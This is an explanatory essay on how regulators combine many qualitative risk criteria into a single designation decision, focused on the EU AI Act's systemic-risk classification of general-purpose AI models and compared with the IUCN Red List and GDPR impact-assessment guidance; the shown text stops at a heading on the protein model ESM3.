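# Combining many qualitative risk criteria into one regulatory yes or no

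## How a list of criteria becomes a yes or no

The European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024, places extra duties on companies whose models are classed as general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. General-purpose models can do many different kinds of task, as the models behind chatbots can, and this category is for the most capable or far-reaching of them. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can formally designate a model as belonging to the category, and in doing so it must "take into account" seven criteria. These range from the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the number of registered end-users, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13*. The list has no weights, formula or minimum number of criteria that a model must meet. The European Commission's text of *Recital 111*, an explanatory passage in the Act, describes the decision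 as an "overall assessment", which means that the Commission judges all the criteria together to reach a yes or no.

AI companies face much the same task under their own safety frameworks. These frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, in hacking for instance, at which the company must apply stronger safeguards. The company has to combine evidence from many tests and many opinions into one answer about whether a model has reached a threshold.

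### Five steps

It helps to take such a decision apart.

1. Someone chooses the criteria. A criterion is one feature that the decision-maker must consider, such as a model's number of users.
2. An assessor rates the case on each criterion. A rating is a judgment of how the case stands on that criterion, in words or on a scale.
3. The decision-maker combines the ratings. The combination rule, stated or unstated, is whatever turns the ratings into one answer.
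4. The decision-maker applies a cut-off, the score or level at which the answer changes from no to yes.
5. The affected party challenges the answer, or the decision-maker reviews it.

For AI models, the EU's legislators took the first step by writing the list of criteria themselves, though the Commission may update it. The amending regulation of July 2026, on EUR-Lex, changed other annexes but not the one containing this list. The cut-off is stated only in words. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, the model must have capabilities or an impact "equivalent" to high-impact capabilities, which Recital 111 defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. The cut-off therefore rises whenever a laboratory releases a more capable model than the existing ones. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 52*, a provider can ask for reassessment six months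 after designation if it has new and detailed reasons. The rules do not specify the third step.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, has a simpler test based on the number of users, so there are no criteria to weigh against each other. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT under the Act as a very large online search engine. According to Xinhua's *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under additional regulatory requirements* (2026), the service had reported at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, which is the threshold. The Commission still had to decide that a chatbot is a search engine, which people can dispute even when they agree on the number of users. It reasoned that ChatGPT can respond to users' queries, including by searching the web.

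### What the ratings can bear

Ratings come in different kinds, and the kind determines which arithmetic makes sense. The usual classification comes from the psychologist Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*. On a nominal scale the numbers are only names, like the numbers of football players. On an ordinal scale they give only an order, as in Stevens's example of the hardness of minerals. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences stand for equal amounts, but the zero is a convention, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale, such as length or a count, has both equal differences and a true zero.

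The AI Act's seven criteria mix different kinds of measurement. Training computation and user numbers are counts, types of input and output (text, images, biological sequences) are unordered categories, and a model's level of autonomy is ordinal at best. Even a count is not a ratio scale when used to measure risk, because a model with twice the users is not necessarily twice as dangerous.

Stevens held that a statistic suits a scale only if the conclusions drawn from it stay the same under every relabelling the scale permits. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) illustrates this with length. Inches and centimetres are equally legitimate, so no conclusion should depend on which one the researcher picked. On an ordinal scale, any set of numbers that keeps the order is legitimate, and switching from one set to another can change which of two totals is larger.

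Suppose an assessor rates two imaginary models as low, medium or high on autonomy, access to tools, and reach.

| Model | Autonomy, tools, reach | Total if low = 1, medium = 2, high = 3 | Total if low = 1, medium = 2, high = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | medium, medium, medium | 6 | 6 |
| B | high, low, low | 5 | 7 |

Both codings preserve the order of the ratings. If "high" is worth 3, A reaches every cut-off that B reaches, but if it is worth 5, B reaches every cut-off that A reaches. The models are the same in both columns. Only the assessor's view of how much worse "high" is than "medium" has changed, and the words on the rating form don't specify that.

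Stevens conceded that averaging ordinal ratings often gives useful results and that banning it would probably do no good. The error depends on how unequal the steps between ratings are. Some statisticians reject his whole scheme. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object that people who use it to guide statistical software leave the classical criticisms unanswered and ignore decades of progress in data analysis. That is a fair objection to treating the four scales as a list of forbidden calculations. When a total decides the case, it is probably enough for a regulator to check whether another reasonable coding of the ratings changes the answer.

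The median passes Stevens's test, because A's median rating is medium and B's is low under any coding that keeps the order. But it is not obviously a better choice, because it ignores B's one high rating, which may be what the regulator most needs to know.

### Unweighted is not equally weighted

A criterion's weight is how much a given step up on it counts relative to steps up on the others. A list without weights is not the same as a list with equal weights, because equal weighting is itself a choice, and the AI Act's legislators did not write it down. The wording of the list would allow one official to treat autonomy as nearly decisive and the number of parameters as nearly irrelevant, and a successor to do the opposite. When the criteria point in different directions, some have to count for more than others. Because the law sets no weights, that choice falls to whoever decides, who may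 make it differently from one case to the next and may not be able to say afterwards how they made it.

Equal weights would not be neutral. Three of the seven criteria are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, and the computation used in training. By a common approximation, the computation needed to train a language model is about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the data. So if an assessor measures the data set by its size and gives each criterion one seventh of the weight, the scale of training gets three sevenths, even though the three measures largely overlap. Autonomy, benchmark results and access to tools together get only one seventh, because they are grouped in a single criterion. Splitting one criterion into two, or merging two into one, therefore changes the weights even if no one intends it to.

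Some combination rules depend on weights, and others barely use them. Under a compensatory rule, such as adding up points, a high rating on one criterion can make up for a low rating on another, and the weights determine by how much. Under a veto rule, one rating decides the answer whatever the other ratings are, so it doesn't need to be weighed against them. For example, a regulator could decide to designate any model that gives a novice serious help with a biological weapon, however few people use it.

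A presumption is a legal default that follows from one easily checked fact and, unlike a veto, can be rebutted. Under the AI Act, for example, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its provider used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary arithmetic steps) to train it. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. It may argue that its model is an exception, but it has the burden of proof, so the classification stands if it cannot show this.

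An official who makes an overall assessment may be using any of these rules, or a different one each time, without stating which. The opposite extreme is a scoring formula, a fixed calculation that turns ratings or measurements into a number to compare with a cut-off. The formula's weights are written down, so anyone can challenge them.

### Two ways to be wrong

A false yes puts a model that does not pose the risk into the category, and a missed yes leaves out one that does. The provider bears most of the burden of a false yes, through testing, paperwork and perhaps a delayed European release, and passes some of it on to customers. A missed yes exposes the public to the risk, and most people will not know that anyone made a decision.

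Under Article 52, a provider can contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission, and can ask for reassessment after a designation. The article has no equivalent procedure for a citizen who thinks the Commission has overlooked a dangerous model. The closest equivalent is a "qualified alert" from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts, which can prompt a designation. The Commission will therefore hear about a suspected mistaken yes from companies with lawyers and money at stake, and about dangerous models it has missed if the experts notice them.

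How cautious the cut-off should be depends on the relative cost of the two errors, and the arithmetic is short. Let *p* be the probability that a model really presents the risk, *F* the cost of a false yes and *M* the cost of a missed yes. Answering yes has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and answering no has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Yes is the cheaper answer when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

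If a missed yes is nine times as bad as a false one, the Commission should designate any model with more than a 10% chance of presenting the risk. That threshold rises to 50% if the two errors are equally bad. Two officials could agree on every rating and every weight and still give opposite answers because they disagree about *M*, which the seven criteria do not help them settle.

Moving the cut-off reduces either false positives or false negatives but increases the other. To reduce both, the regulator needs better information or less noise. Noise is unwanted variation between judgments of the same case, whether by different assessors or by one assessor at different times. With enough noise, two nearly identical models close to the cut-off can get different answers, and at least one of the answers is probably wrong.

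### Why a legislature might leave the weights blank

Legal scholars know this problem as the choice between rules and standards. In the leading economic treatment, *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the law professor Louis Kaplow distinguishes the two by when their content is decided. A rule gets its content before people act, while a standard gets it afterwards, when an adjudicator looks at what they did. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at excessive speed is a standard.

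Kaplow compares rules and standards mostly by their costs. Rules usually cost more to make, because someone has to investigate and settle the details in advance. Standards cost more to use, because each person has to guess what the law will require and each adjudicator has to work it out. The law-maker bears the cost of making a rule once, while the costs of using a standard recur with every case, so rules suit common, repetitive conduct and standards suit rare, varied conduct. Kaplow adds that when people can find out cheaply what a rule requires, they are more likely to follow it than a standard whose content is settled later.

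Judged by how often the decision arises, the designation of AI models looks like a case for a standard. Only a few companies train models near the frontier, and the next model may be dangerous in a way that nobody listed. The speed of technical change also favors a standard. Recital 111 says that the computation threshold will need adjusting as algorithms and hardware improve, and that a model's full capabilities may be better understood only after its release. A formula with seven weights would have become outdated at least as fast as a single number. A known cut-off also invites evasion, because a company can stop training just below it or look for gains that the measurement does not count. It has less reason to do so if the Commission can designate the model anyway.

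Kaplow's point about behaviour favours a fixed threshold. A developer planning a training run can estimate in advance whether it will pass 10^25 floating-point operations, but not how the Commission will judge seven unweighted criteria. The other objection is unequal treatment. Because the criteria have no fixed weights, two similar models can get different answers, and the developer who loses will find it hard to prove the treatment was unequal. An unexpected designation is at least milder than an unexpected penalty, because designation by itself brings new duties but no fine.

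Kaplow observed that a standard can become something like a rule once adjudicators have decided some cases and others can rely on those decisions as precedent. This works only if outsiders can see the reasoning. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of the models in the category, but a list of names would not show how much weight the Commission gave each criterion.

All of this assumes that people respond to law roughly as rational-choice theory predicts. Korobkin's *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (2000) still considers incentives but drops that assumption. The assumption is probably more plausible for AI companies with legal departments than for drivers.

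Kaplow's most useful distinction for lists of criteria is between how detailed a law is and when that detail is settled. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow 2012) restates these as the two basic characteristics of legal commands. Critics who conclude that rules are crude tend to compare a crude rule with a subtle standard, which changes both the detail and the timing. The 10^25 presumption is simple and settled in advance, while the Commission's overall assessment is detailed and settled later. A published formula covering all seven criteria would be both detailed and settled in advance. A developer could work out its own answer, and with sensible weights the formula should misclassify fewer models than computation alone.

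So the crudeness of a single number does not by itself justify leaving the weights unspecified. Anyone defending an open list has to argue that nobody yet knows good weights, or that good weights would soon become outdated. Both arguments were plausible when the Act passed in 2024. The first should weaken as regulators see more models and learn which criteria were associated with danger.

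## Rules for combining criteria, worked on one example

Suppose a regulator rates three invented models on five criteria, from 0 (lowest) to 4 (highest).

| Criterion | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Autonomy and tools | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Reach | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Training scale | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Range of inputs and outputs | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Model A is a small specialist, say one that finds and exploits software flaws on its own, and only a few laboratories use it. Model B is a good general model with a moderate number of users. Model C is an ageing consumer chatbot that cost a lot to train and is hugely popular but not very capable. A model meets a criterion if its rating is 3 or more, so A meets two criteria, and B and C meet three each.

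The five ratings are *x*₁ to *x*₅, in the order of the table, and *m* is the number of criteria that a model meets. The results of applying eight combination rules to these ratings are below.

| Rule | The answer is yes if | Yes for |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria met | *m* = 5 | none |
| Any criterion met | *m* ≥ 1 | A, B, C |
| At least three met | *m* ≥ 3 | B, C |
| No rating below 2 | the smallest *x* ≥ 2 | B |
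| Equal-weight mean | (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ + *x*₄ + *x*₅) / 5 ≥ 2.5 | B, C |
| Half the weight on capability | *x*₁/2 + (*x*₂ + *x*₃ + *x*₄ + *x*₅)/8 ≥ 2.5 | A, B |
| Capability first, then the rest | *x*₁ ≥ 3, and at least one other rating ≥ 3 | A, B |
| Capability first, the rest as tie-breakers | the model is in the top two when ranked by *x*₁, with the other ratings separating ties | A, B |

The eight rules produce five different sets of designated models.

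### Counting the criteria a model meets

Under "all", "any" and "at least three", the answer is yes if the model meets at least *k* criteria, and only the value of *k* differs. Raising *k* means fewer false yeses and more missed yeses.

The choice of rule can greatly change how often rating errors lead to a wrong answer. Suppose a harmless model meets none of the five criteria, but an assessor wrongly rates it as meeting each one 10% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of a false yes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, under "any", below 1% under "at least three", and one in 100,000 under "all". If a model meets all five criteria and the assessor overlooks each one 10% of the time, "all" misses the model 41% of the time and "any" almost never does. Real mistakes are probably not independent, because an assessor who is impressed by a model will tend to overrate it on several criteria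 at once. This narrows the gaps between the rules' error rates but doesn't change their order.

A count ignores how far each rating is from the threshold. Model A's two 4s count the same as two 3s would, and Model B meets its three criteria with only a 3 on each, so a slightly stricter assessor could reduce B's count to two. But counting avoids the problem of doing arithmetic on ordinal ratings, because every model still meets the same criteria if the regulator relabels "4" as "6".

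#### Any one is enough: the Red List

The best-known "any" rule is probably the one behind the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) Red List of threatened species. It uses five criteria with numerical thresholds, which are roughly a steep fall in population, a small range that is shrinking or breaking up, a small and declining population, a very small population or range, and a calculated probability of extinction. A species needs to meet only one. If it meets several, assessors use the one that gives the highest category of threat. Akçakaya, Milner-Gulland and colleagues (2026), in *Three decades of classifying threatened species*, compare this to an emergency room, where doctors attend to a patient's worst symptom rather than average them all. By 2025 assessors had classified 172,620 species this way and found 48,646 of them threatened.

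One reason for the rule is missing data. For many fishes, invertebrates and plants, nobody knows the population size. Averaging the criteria would require guessing the missing value, and a rule requiring all of them could never produce a yes for these species. Under the Red List rule, assessors use whichever criteria they have data for, and if they cannot infer the risk, they class the species as Data Deficient. An AI regulator that cannot find out how many people use a model would have the same problem.

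Adding a criterion to an "any" rule can turn a no into a yes but never the reverse, so a long list of loose criteria catches nearly everything. Akçakaya and colleagues warn that a change made to catch every species at risk could also list many with negligible risk. They want anyone who proposes a new measure to show, in theory and in data, how it is related to extinction. IUCN has left the criteria and thresholds unchanged since 2001 because comparisons over time need a stable system (IUCN 2024).

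The system is hard to test because a listing often leads people to protect the species, so its survival doesn't show whether the listing was right. Researchers have therefore tested the system on past cases. In one test that the review describes, assessors applied the criteria to pairs of related species, one extinct and one surviving, using data from before the extinction. They put the extinct species in high-threat categories and the survivors in low ones, but results varied a lot between assessors, who read the same evidence differently. Many of the people who wrote the review belong to IUCN bodies, so its general praise for the system is weaker evidence than this test, which had known outcomes. The test also suggests that a written rule can remove disagreement about how to combine the ratings, but not about the ratings themselves.

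An "any" rule makes sense when each criterion is enough on its own to justify a yes. That is plausible when a species has lost nearly all its population, but much less so for the number of parameters, one of the AI Act's criteria, since a large model can be harmless. Among the invented models, C qualifies under this rule on its popularity and training cost alone.

#### All of them: conditions for a definition

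IUCN uses an "all" rule elsewhere in the same guidelines. When people have moved a species outside its natural range, assessors include the new population only if it passes four tests: the move was probably meant to reduce the risk of extinction, the new site is close to the natural range, the animals or plants have produced viable offspring, and at least five years have passed since the move. OpenAI's framework uses a five-part test of this kind to choose which dangers to track.

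Under an "all" rule, failing any one criterion makes the answer no. This suits necessary conditions, where a case that fails one is outside the definition. But when the rule is used to identify dangerous models, it is much more likely to miss a dangerous model than to wrongly flag a safe one. Model A could have the highest possible rating for capability and autonomy and still get a no because few people use it.

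#### Two of nine: data protection impact assessments

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) poses a problem much like the AI Act's. An organisation must write a data protection impact assessment before it handles personal data in a way "likely to result in a high risk" to people. The GDPR lists three situations that always require one, including large-scale processing of health data. In all other cases, the organisation must judge for itself whether the risk is high.

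EU privacy regulators set out nine criteria for judging whether data processing is high-risk and needs an impact assessment, in the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2017). The criteria are scoring or profiling people, automated decisions with legal or similar effects, systematic monitoring, sensitive data, large scale, combining datasets, data about vulnerable people, innovative technology, and processing that keeps people from a right or a service. Processing that meets two of these usually needs an assessment, but one can be enough. An organisation may also decide that processing that meets two or more is not high-risk, provided it records its reasons and the views of its data protection officer.

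In the Working Party's own examples, two cases that each meet two criteria get different answers. A company that monitors its employees' computers and internet use meets the criteria of systematic monitoring and vulnerable people (employees count as vulnerable because of the employer's power over them), and the answer is yes. A doctor who practises alone and keeps patients' records meets the criteria of sensitive data and vulnerable people, but the answer is no, so an organisation that only counted criteria would get this case wrong. The legislators had in effect already settled the doctor's case in an explanatory passage of the GDPR.

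A second weakness is that criteria can overlap. The Working Party illustrates "scoring" with a financial institution that screens customers against a credit reference database, and "keeps people from a service" with a bank that does the same thing to decide on loans. One activity therefore meets two criteria, and a count treats what is largely the same evidence as two separate pieces.

Brazil's data protection authority partly addresses this. *DPIA* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the authority's guidance borrows criteria that pair one general feature, such as large scale, with one specific feature, such as children's data, so two overlapping features from the same group are not enough. For the invented models, a regulator could require at least one of capability and autonomy, and at least one of reach, training scale and range. Only B would pass, since A has nothing in the second group and C has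 nothing in the first. This result is reasonable if a model needs both ability and spread to be dangerous, but not if a few skilled users of A could do great harm.

Overall, the nine-criteria guide leans towards false yeses. The Working Party recommends doing an assessment whenever it is unclear whether the law requires one, and tells organisations to count criteria regardless of planned safeguards. This is easy to defend, because after a false yes the organisation only has to write an unnecessary analysis, while skipping a required one risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The same leaning would be harder to justify where a yes brings years of extra duties.

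The guide is still in use. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which replaced the Working Party, endorsed it in May 2018, and the EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026), a draft form for public consultation, repeats the nine criteria as tick-boxes. Counting may matter less under the proposed Digital Omnibus, an EU bill to simplify digital rules, because organisations could look up many activities instead. The EDPB would draw up one list of processing that needs an assessment and one of processing that does not, as the law firm Matheson's *EDPB adopts common DPIA template* explains. National governments agreed their negotiating position on the bill's data rules on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

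### A floor under every rating

"No rating below 2" is the "all" rule with a lower threshold. Only B passes, because A has a 0 for reach and C has 1s for capability and autonomy. Examinations often set a minimum mark for every paper in this way.

The rule depends only on the worst rating. A model rated 2 on all five criteria passes, while one rated 4 on four criteria and 1 on the fifth fails. This is sensible for an examination, where the examiners want candidates without serious gaps. But a model with gaps can still be dangerous, so the rule produces missed yeses for models that are extreme in one respect. A floor is more useful as part of a larger rule. For instance, a regulator might ignore any model with almost no capability, whatever its total.

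### Averages, and what the weights do

A mean is the simplest compensatory rule. B and C both score 13 out of 20, a mean of 2.6, and pass the cut-off of 2.5. A scores 10, a mean of 2.0, and fails because its two 4s do not offset a 0 and two 1s.

The mean uses all the ratings but does not reflect how they are spread. A model rated 2 on every criterion has the same mean as A, though hardly anyone would think the two equally dangerous. The mean also depends on how the ratings are coded. If the regulator decides that a 4 should count as 6, A's mean rises to 2.8 and it passes. An advantage of the mean is that a one-point error on one criterion moves it by only 0.2, though that is enough to fail B or C, which pass by 0.1.

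If capability gets half the weight and each of the other criteria gets an eighth, with the same ratings and cut-off, the results for models A and C reverse. A rises to 2.75 and passes, while C drops to 2.0 and fails.

It is easy to find where the swap happens. Let *w* be the weight on capability, and divide the remaining weight equally among the other four criteria. The scores are then:

- A: 1.5 + 2.5*w*
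- B: 2.5 + 0.5*w*
- C: 3 − 2*w*

C passes if *w* is at most 0.25, and A passes if *w* is at least 0.4. Between those values, only B passes. So an official who gives capability a fifth of the weight will disagree with a colleague who gives it two fifths about two of the three models, even though both could fairly say they took every criterion into account.

B's result stays the same only because the weight was shifted to capability. If half the weight goes to reach instead, B's score drops to about 2.4 and it fails, leaving C as the only model that passes. With three models and five criteria, a determined official could get most of the results they wanted by choosing the weights after seeing the ratings. Fixing the weights before seeing the ratings prevents this.

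The weights and the cut-off determine which error is more likely with a weighted mean. Equal weights tend to miss narrow, powerful models like A and to catch broad, mild ones like C. Heavy weight on capability does the opposite. The right weights can't be worked out from the ratings. Decision analysts derive weights from the trade-offs a decision-maker would accept, which at least gives people something definite to debate. Some bank regulators and environmental agencies use weighted scores with a cut-off.

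### One criterion first

A regulator that cares mostly about capability can rate it first and stop if the rating is low. In the first version of this rule, a model that meets the capability criterion must also meet at least one other to pass. A and B pass. C fails on capability, so the regulator doesn't need to rate it on the other four criteria.

The saving matters when ratings are expensive, as tests of dangerous capabilities can be, but the rule makes everything depend on the first rating. A model rated 2 on capability and 4 on everything else gets a no, although its score of 3.0 passes even on the mean that gives capability half the weight. The rule therefore tends to produce missed yeses when harm doesn't depend on unusual ability, as when a mediocre chatbot gives poor medical advice to a hundred million people. It also has no protection against noise in the capability rating, because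 high ratings on other criteria can't make up for one that is too low.

In the second version, the regulator ranks the models by capability and uses the other criteria only to break ties. This is called a lexicographic rule, because dictionaries order words the same way, by the first letter and then the next. The rule produces only a ranking, so the regulator also needs a quota. If it has enough staff to examine two models this year, it picks A and B.

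The tie-breakers matter less than they seem to. Ties are common on a scale from 0 to 4, but if the regulator measured capability as a percentage on a test, two models would rarely tie. The other four criteria would then almost never affect the ranking, though an official could still say that the regulator considers them.

### Combining probability and severity

The AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, but it also doesn't say how to combine these two. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) goes through the possible readings. The paper covers the Act's rules for AI systems put to particular uses, such as software that assists judges, rather than the designation of general-purpose models, but the same difficulty arises for both.

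The most familiar reading is expected risk. For each possible harm *E*, multiply its probability *P*(*E*) by its severity *s*(*E*), and add up the results:

expected risk = Σ *P*(*E*) × *s*(*E*)

A 30% chance of 1,000 units of harm and a 70% chance of no harm give an expected harm of 300 units. The system is high-risk if the expected harm exceeds a cut-off. This is a compensatory rule, meaning that a low enough probability can offset any severity. A catastrophic harm can therefore count as minimal risk because it is unlikely, which Gasiola and colleagues call a blind spot.

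The alternative is to assess one component first. Under a severity-first approach, the regulator rates severity, applies a threshold, and spends money on estimating probability only for the systems that exceed it. Under a probability-first approach, it screens for probability and then assesses severity.

Three invented systems show how the readings differ. In this example, a system is high-risk if its expected risk is above 5. The severity-first regulator starts by dropping every system with a severity below 50, and the probability-first regulator starts by dropping every system with a probability below 50%.

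| System | Severity | Probability | Expected risk | Expected risk only | Severity first | Probability first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90 | 10% | 9 | yes | yes | no |
| Y | 10 | 80% | 8 | yes | no | yes |
| Z | 100 | 1% | 1 | no | no | no |

The outcomes for X and Y swap depending on which component comes first. Gasiola and colleagues correctly attribute this to order, but order matters here only because each regulator applies just one of the two screens, severity or probability, before turning to expected risk. The probability screen excludes X, and the severity screen excludes Y. If every system had to pass both screens, the same systems would remain in either order.

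Both regulators miss System Z. The probability-first regulator would never examine it, and the severity-first regulator examines it but then dismisses it because its expected risk is low. To catch Z, the rule has to let severity decide the answer alone, as a veto.

Gasiola and colleagues find roughly this approach in the Act. With some exceptions, the Act prohibits police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public places, regardless of how likely harm is in a given case. Its list of high-risk uses likewise starts from uses where harm would be severe, and only afterwards can a provider argue that its system poses no significant risk. They conclude that the Act implies a severity-first approach. This reading fits the prohibitions well but is less certain for the high-risk list, since legislators may have considered probability when choosing what to put on it. Some prohibitions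 also mention probability directly, including one on exploiting vulnerable people that requires significant harm to be at least "reasonably likely". Gasiola and colleagues treat such wording as a second step after severity.

Screening for severity first also has a practical advantage, since severity often has no natural unit. An EU court once awarded €400 to a person whose data the Commission had unlawfully sent abroad, but nobody has a price for the rule of law. Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking such harms instead of pricing them. A ranking is enough for a severity screen, which only sorts harms above or below a line, but calculating expected risk requires numbers that can be multiplied.

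Rijo notes that organisations still commonly multiply ranks in data protection impact assessments, scoring risk as likelihood times severity on qualitative scales. If both scales run from 1 to 4, an unlikely disaster (1 × 4) ties with a near-certain nuisance (4 × 1), but if the top severity rank were numbered 10 instead of 4, the disaster would score higher. Multiplication also makes the whole score zero whenever one factor is zero. If capability is used as a crude stand-in for severity and reach for probability, the first three models score 0 for A, 6 for B and 4 for C. A scores 0 because its reach is rated 0, even though it has the highest capability rating of the three and "0" on the reach scale meant only "lowest".

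Probability is also ambiguous because it depends on which event is chosen. Suppose a chatbot causes harm in one conversation in a million and has ten million conversations a year. The probability of harm is 0.0001% per conversation and, if conversations are independent, over 99.99% per year. A probability screen would drop the system from consideration if it used the per-conversation figure, but not if it used the annual one. A provider could also assign zero probability, and therefore zero expected risk, to a harm nobody has yet observed, which would give the provider a reason not to look for it. Gasiola and colleagues call choosing a convenient interpretation "risk hacking" and recommend that regulators require estimates under several interpretations of probability, since no single one suits every case.

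They also think that probability and severity should not settle the classification by themselves. In their view, the Act also weighs a system's purpose and the cost of regulating it. The Act bans software that infers employees' emotions at work but allows it for medical or safety reasons, so it can ban one system and allow another that intrudes on employees just as much. Adding purpose and cost makes the result more proportionate, but it also gives the regulator two more factors to weigh without stated weights.

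## Overall assessment under the EU AI Act

The AI Act applies several of these rules together when it classifies general-purpose models. A model can enter the systemic-risk category by either of two routes, which is an "any" rule. One route relies mainly on a presumption, and the other on an overall assessment of seven criteria. The amending regulation of July 2026 left both routes unchanged.

### Two routes into the category

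Under Article 51(1)(a), a general-purpose AI model is classified as having systemic risk if "appropriate technical tools and methodologies" show that it has high-impact capabilities. The Act names no specific benchmark or score, so in practice the test is whether a model was trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, above which the Act presumes it has such capabilities. Carey (2025) estimates in *Regulating Uncertainty* that around 25 models exceed this threshold.

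Article 51(1)(b) covers models that the presumption misses. Under the European Commission's consolidated text, the Commission can decide that a model has "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to high-impact capabilities, taking into account the seven criteria in Annex XIII.

Both routes lead to the same duties. Providers must address risks such as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, and the Commission's AI Office has enforced the rules since 2 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Above 10^25 operations, the provider must act first by notifying the Commission, while below that threshold the process starts only if the Commission opens a case.

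### The seven criteria

The list in Holistic AI's *Annex XIII* begins with parameters, data and computation, which are overlapping measures of training scale. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of data needs about 6 × 10^24 operations to train, and doubling either figure raises the total above 10^25. A model that is not covered by the presumption will therefore tend to rate low on all three measures, and an official who simply counted criteria would start with three noes.

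Many models use only some of their parameters for each word they produce, so the total number of parameters overstates the computation they do. Data quality and data size can support opposite conclusions, since a small, well-filtered data set may produce a better model than a huge one. Training computation is the easiest of the three to estimate from outside, because the annex allows the Commission to infer it from the cost, duration or energy use of training. Recital 111 also includes computation used to generate synthetic training data, which matters for small models trained on the output of large ones.

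The fourth criterion is the type of input and output, such as text to text, text to image, or biological sequences. These are categories, so nobody can rank them without first deciding which types are more dangerous. The annex refers to "state of the art thresholds" for each type, but the Act sets none.

The fifth criterion, benchmarks and evaluations, is the closest of the seven to the subject of Article 51. It covers the number of tasks a model can do without extra training, how well it learns new ones, its autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can use. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, has proposed a formula for combining benchmark results, but the annex has none. Access to tools depends partly on the product built around a model, so a provider can change an old model's rating by connecting it to a web browser or a payment system, without changing the model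 itself.

The sixth criterion is whether the model has a high impact on the EU's internal market because of its reach. High impact is presumed once the provider has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. This presumption settles only the rating on this criterion and does not decide whether the model is designated. The EU's Digital Markets Act uses the same figure for business users, but also requires 45 million end users and applies a test of the company's size.

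The last criterion is the number of registered end-users. The annex sets no threshold for it, although Carey gives a figure of one million. Both user criteria depend on registration, so they work badly for open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own machines. Such a model could be widely used and have hardly any registered users.

The criteria for capability and reach are the most likely to conflict. In the earlier example, Model A specialized in hacking and had few users, while Model C was a popular chatbot with modest abilities. The annex does not specify which is closer to designation. It also has no criterion for safeguards, benefits, or harm a model has already caused.

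### What the Commission has to decide

Under the annex, the Commission "shall take into account" seven criteria. Carey finds it unclear whether officials should treat the list as exhaustive or pick from it, and correctly notes that nothing explains how to weigh one indicator against another. The word "shall" seems to require the Commission to consider all seven, though it may give some of them almost no weight. It is less clear whether the Commission may add an eighth.

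The cut-off is also not fully settled, because Article 51 and Recital 111 set different standards. Article 51 requires high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities at the level of the most advanced models. Recital 111, in the European Commission's text, compares the model with the capabilities or impact "captured by the set threshold", which is 10^25 operations. Laboratories were already using about that many operations to train models in 2023. In 2026, a model as good as those would meet the recital's standard but fall far short of the article's.

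The Act is also unclear on whether reach alone can be enough for a model to present systemic risk. Recital 111 says a model presents systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". On that wording, Model C could qualify. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, reach a different result from the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65). The definition requires a risk that is "specific to" high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale to the products built on the model. All three elements are necessary, so reach alone would not be enough.

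Hacker and colleagues consider several meanings of "specific to" and conclude, with some regret, that a risk counts only if the most advanced models make it significantly greater. If Model C spread false medical advice to millions of people, but no more than older chatbots did, that harm would fall outside the definition under this reading, however large.

Their reading fits the definition better than the recital does, and a recital cannot override an article. But Article 51(1)(b) itself refers to "capabilities *or* an impact", which is hard to explain if impact alone is never enough. In the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026), Christoph Winter, the commentary's general editor, said that many of the most important provisions "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation". The choice between these readings matters more than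 most choices of weights, because it determines whether capability is necessary or impact alone can be enough.

### From alert to reassessment

The Commission can start a designation on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. Under Article 52, these alerts are for cases where the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. In the European Commission's text of the article, the Commission "may" designate a model, so it is not legally required to do so even after an alert or when a model has the highest rating on all seven criteria.

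A provider whose model falls under the presumption can contest the classification straight away, while the provider of a designated model must wait six months and bring new reasons. The Commission then "may decide" to reassess, but does not have to. If it reassesses and keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

If the cut-off follows the frontier, new reasons for reassessment should not be hard to find. Hacker and colleagues describe a "moving target problem" in which a model can drop out of the category as better models appear, although its risks and uses have not changed. A provider could then win its reassessment by waiting for better models to appear.

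As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have designated any model under Annex XIII. Most frontier models are probably already in the systemic-risk category because of their training computation, so few obvious candidates remain. The institutions are also new. The scientific panel held only its second regular meeting on 23 November 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*).

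### A test case: the protein model ESM3

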